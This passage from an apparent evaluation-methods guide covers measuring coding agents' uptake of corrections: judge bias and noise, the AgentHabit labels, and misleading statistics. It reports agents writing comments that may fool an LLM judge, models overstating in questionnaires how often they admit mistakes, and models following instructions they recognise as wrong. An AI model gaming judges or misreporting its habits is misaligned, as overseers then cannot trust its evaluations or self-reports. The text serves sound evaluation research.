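Unequal errors are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none. An agent that has read "keep it lean" might write code comments like "lean version", and the judge might accept them as evidence that the code is lean. If the judge's specificity fell from 80% to 70% in the vague group, a remark with no effect would appear to have 7 points of uptake. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on different models.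 Its errors may also differ between groups that received different messages, so the tester should estimate them separately for each group.

The judge adds noise as well as bias. According to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), even a fixed version of a judge at temperature zero can change its verdict on close cases when it rescores the same material. Rescoring measures this noise, but not how much the result depends on the choice of judge. Adding more tasks doesn't remove that uncertainty, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projected that averaging several judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change in the cases it examined.

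In chat tests, however, Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model being tested, and that adding questions helped more than using a better judge. A tester can find out which would help more in their own test by scoring a small sample several times with two or three judges.

### Coding how the agent responds

Rates of compliance don't show how an agent handled the correction. *AgentHabit* has four categories that cover this:

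| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| How the agent presents its revision | Admits a mistake; states the change and the reason; states only the change; revises without comment |
| Whether it rechecks the work | Uses a tool; shows a check by hand; claims a check without showing it; no visible check |
| Whether requirements carry over to later outputs | All do; they do after a reminder; only some of the time; never |
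| Whether the result matches the request | Fully; fully with minor extras; partly; not at all |

Suppose the export agent writes "I shouldn't have added settings", deletes them and runs the tests, then builds new settings for date formats. This run would be labeled as admitting a mistake, rechecking the work with a tool, and carrying the requirement over only some of the time. These labels describe the vague and specific groups. They can't replace the uptake calculation because most of them don't apply to placebo runs, which contain no criticism to respond to.

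The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Three people labeled 17 runs on all 23 of AgentHabit's categories, and pairs of them agreed on about 63% of the labels on average. The chosen judge matched the majority in 83.5% of the 364 cases that had one. If the 27 cases without a majority count as misses, its score falls to about 78%. The researchers chose this judge from four candidates because it did well on these same labels, so it may do slightly worse on new runs. AgentHabit covers everyday requests and deliberately leaves out most software work, so anyone using it on coding agents should check the judge against human labels again.

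Asking agents about their habits can't replace testing them. When 14 models answered a questionnaire about their typical behavior, they chose "admits a mistake" 96.4% of the time, but in actual tasks they admitted a mistake in 22.9% of the revisions that followed criticism.

### Results that mislead

A high starting rate limits uptake. Suppose a second agent adds no further packages in 90% of placebo runs and 96% of vague runs. Its uptake is 6 points, compared with 22 for the first agent, but it could have gained at most 10. It also does what the operator wants far more often. Uptake measures the effect of the remark, so it shouldn't be used alone to choose an agent.

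Persistence can look better than it is if the tester follows only the runs that complied at first. Suppose one remark gets 20 of 100 agents to comply and 18 still comply at the end, while another gets 60 of 100 to comply and 42 still do. The first remark seems to last better (90% against 70%), but the second leaves more than twice as many agents doing what the operator asked. The runs that complied at first may also have had easier tasks, so comparing them with the whole placebo group would be unfair. AgentHabit's first category has a similar problem because it leaves out runs in which the agent made no revision after criticism, so an agent that ignores most corrections would still score well if it apologized nicely in response to the rest.

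Scoring agents on obedience rewards them for following mistaken corrections. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 538 faulty programs, each with an instruction that pointed to the wrong part of the code. When asked, the models usually recognized that the instruction was wrong, but they often followed it anyway. The three open-weight models fixed fewer programs with the wrong instruction than with no instruction. GPT-5.3 Codex resisted best and GLM-5 suffered the most damage, so a score based only on obedience could rank them in the wrong order. A test of uptake should include some corrections that the agent ought to question, such as "too heavy, drop the accent package" when customers' names depend on that package. It should report compliance with those corrections separately.

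Averaging over different mixes of remarks can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A has an uptake of 40 points on easy remarks and 10 on hard ones, while agent B has 50 and 15. B is better on both, but if 80% of A's remarks are easy and 80% of B's are hard, A averages 34 points and B averages 22. The mixes can easily differ when each agent's own actions trigger the remarks. The tester should compare agents on each kind of remark first, then use the same mix for both averages.

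An average can also hide a real change. In an early version of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. A vague remark that makes agents install fewer packages but write longer code could leave a combined score for leanness unchanged.
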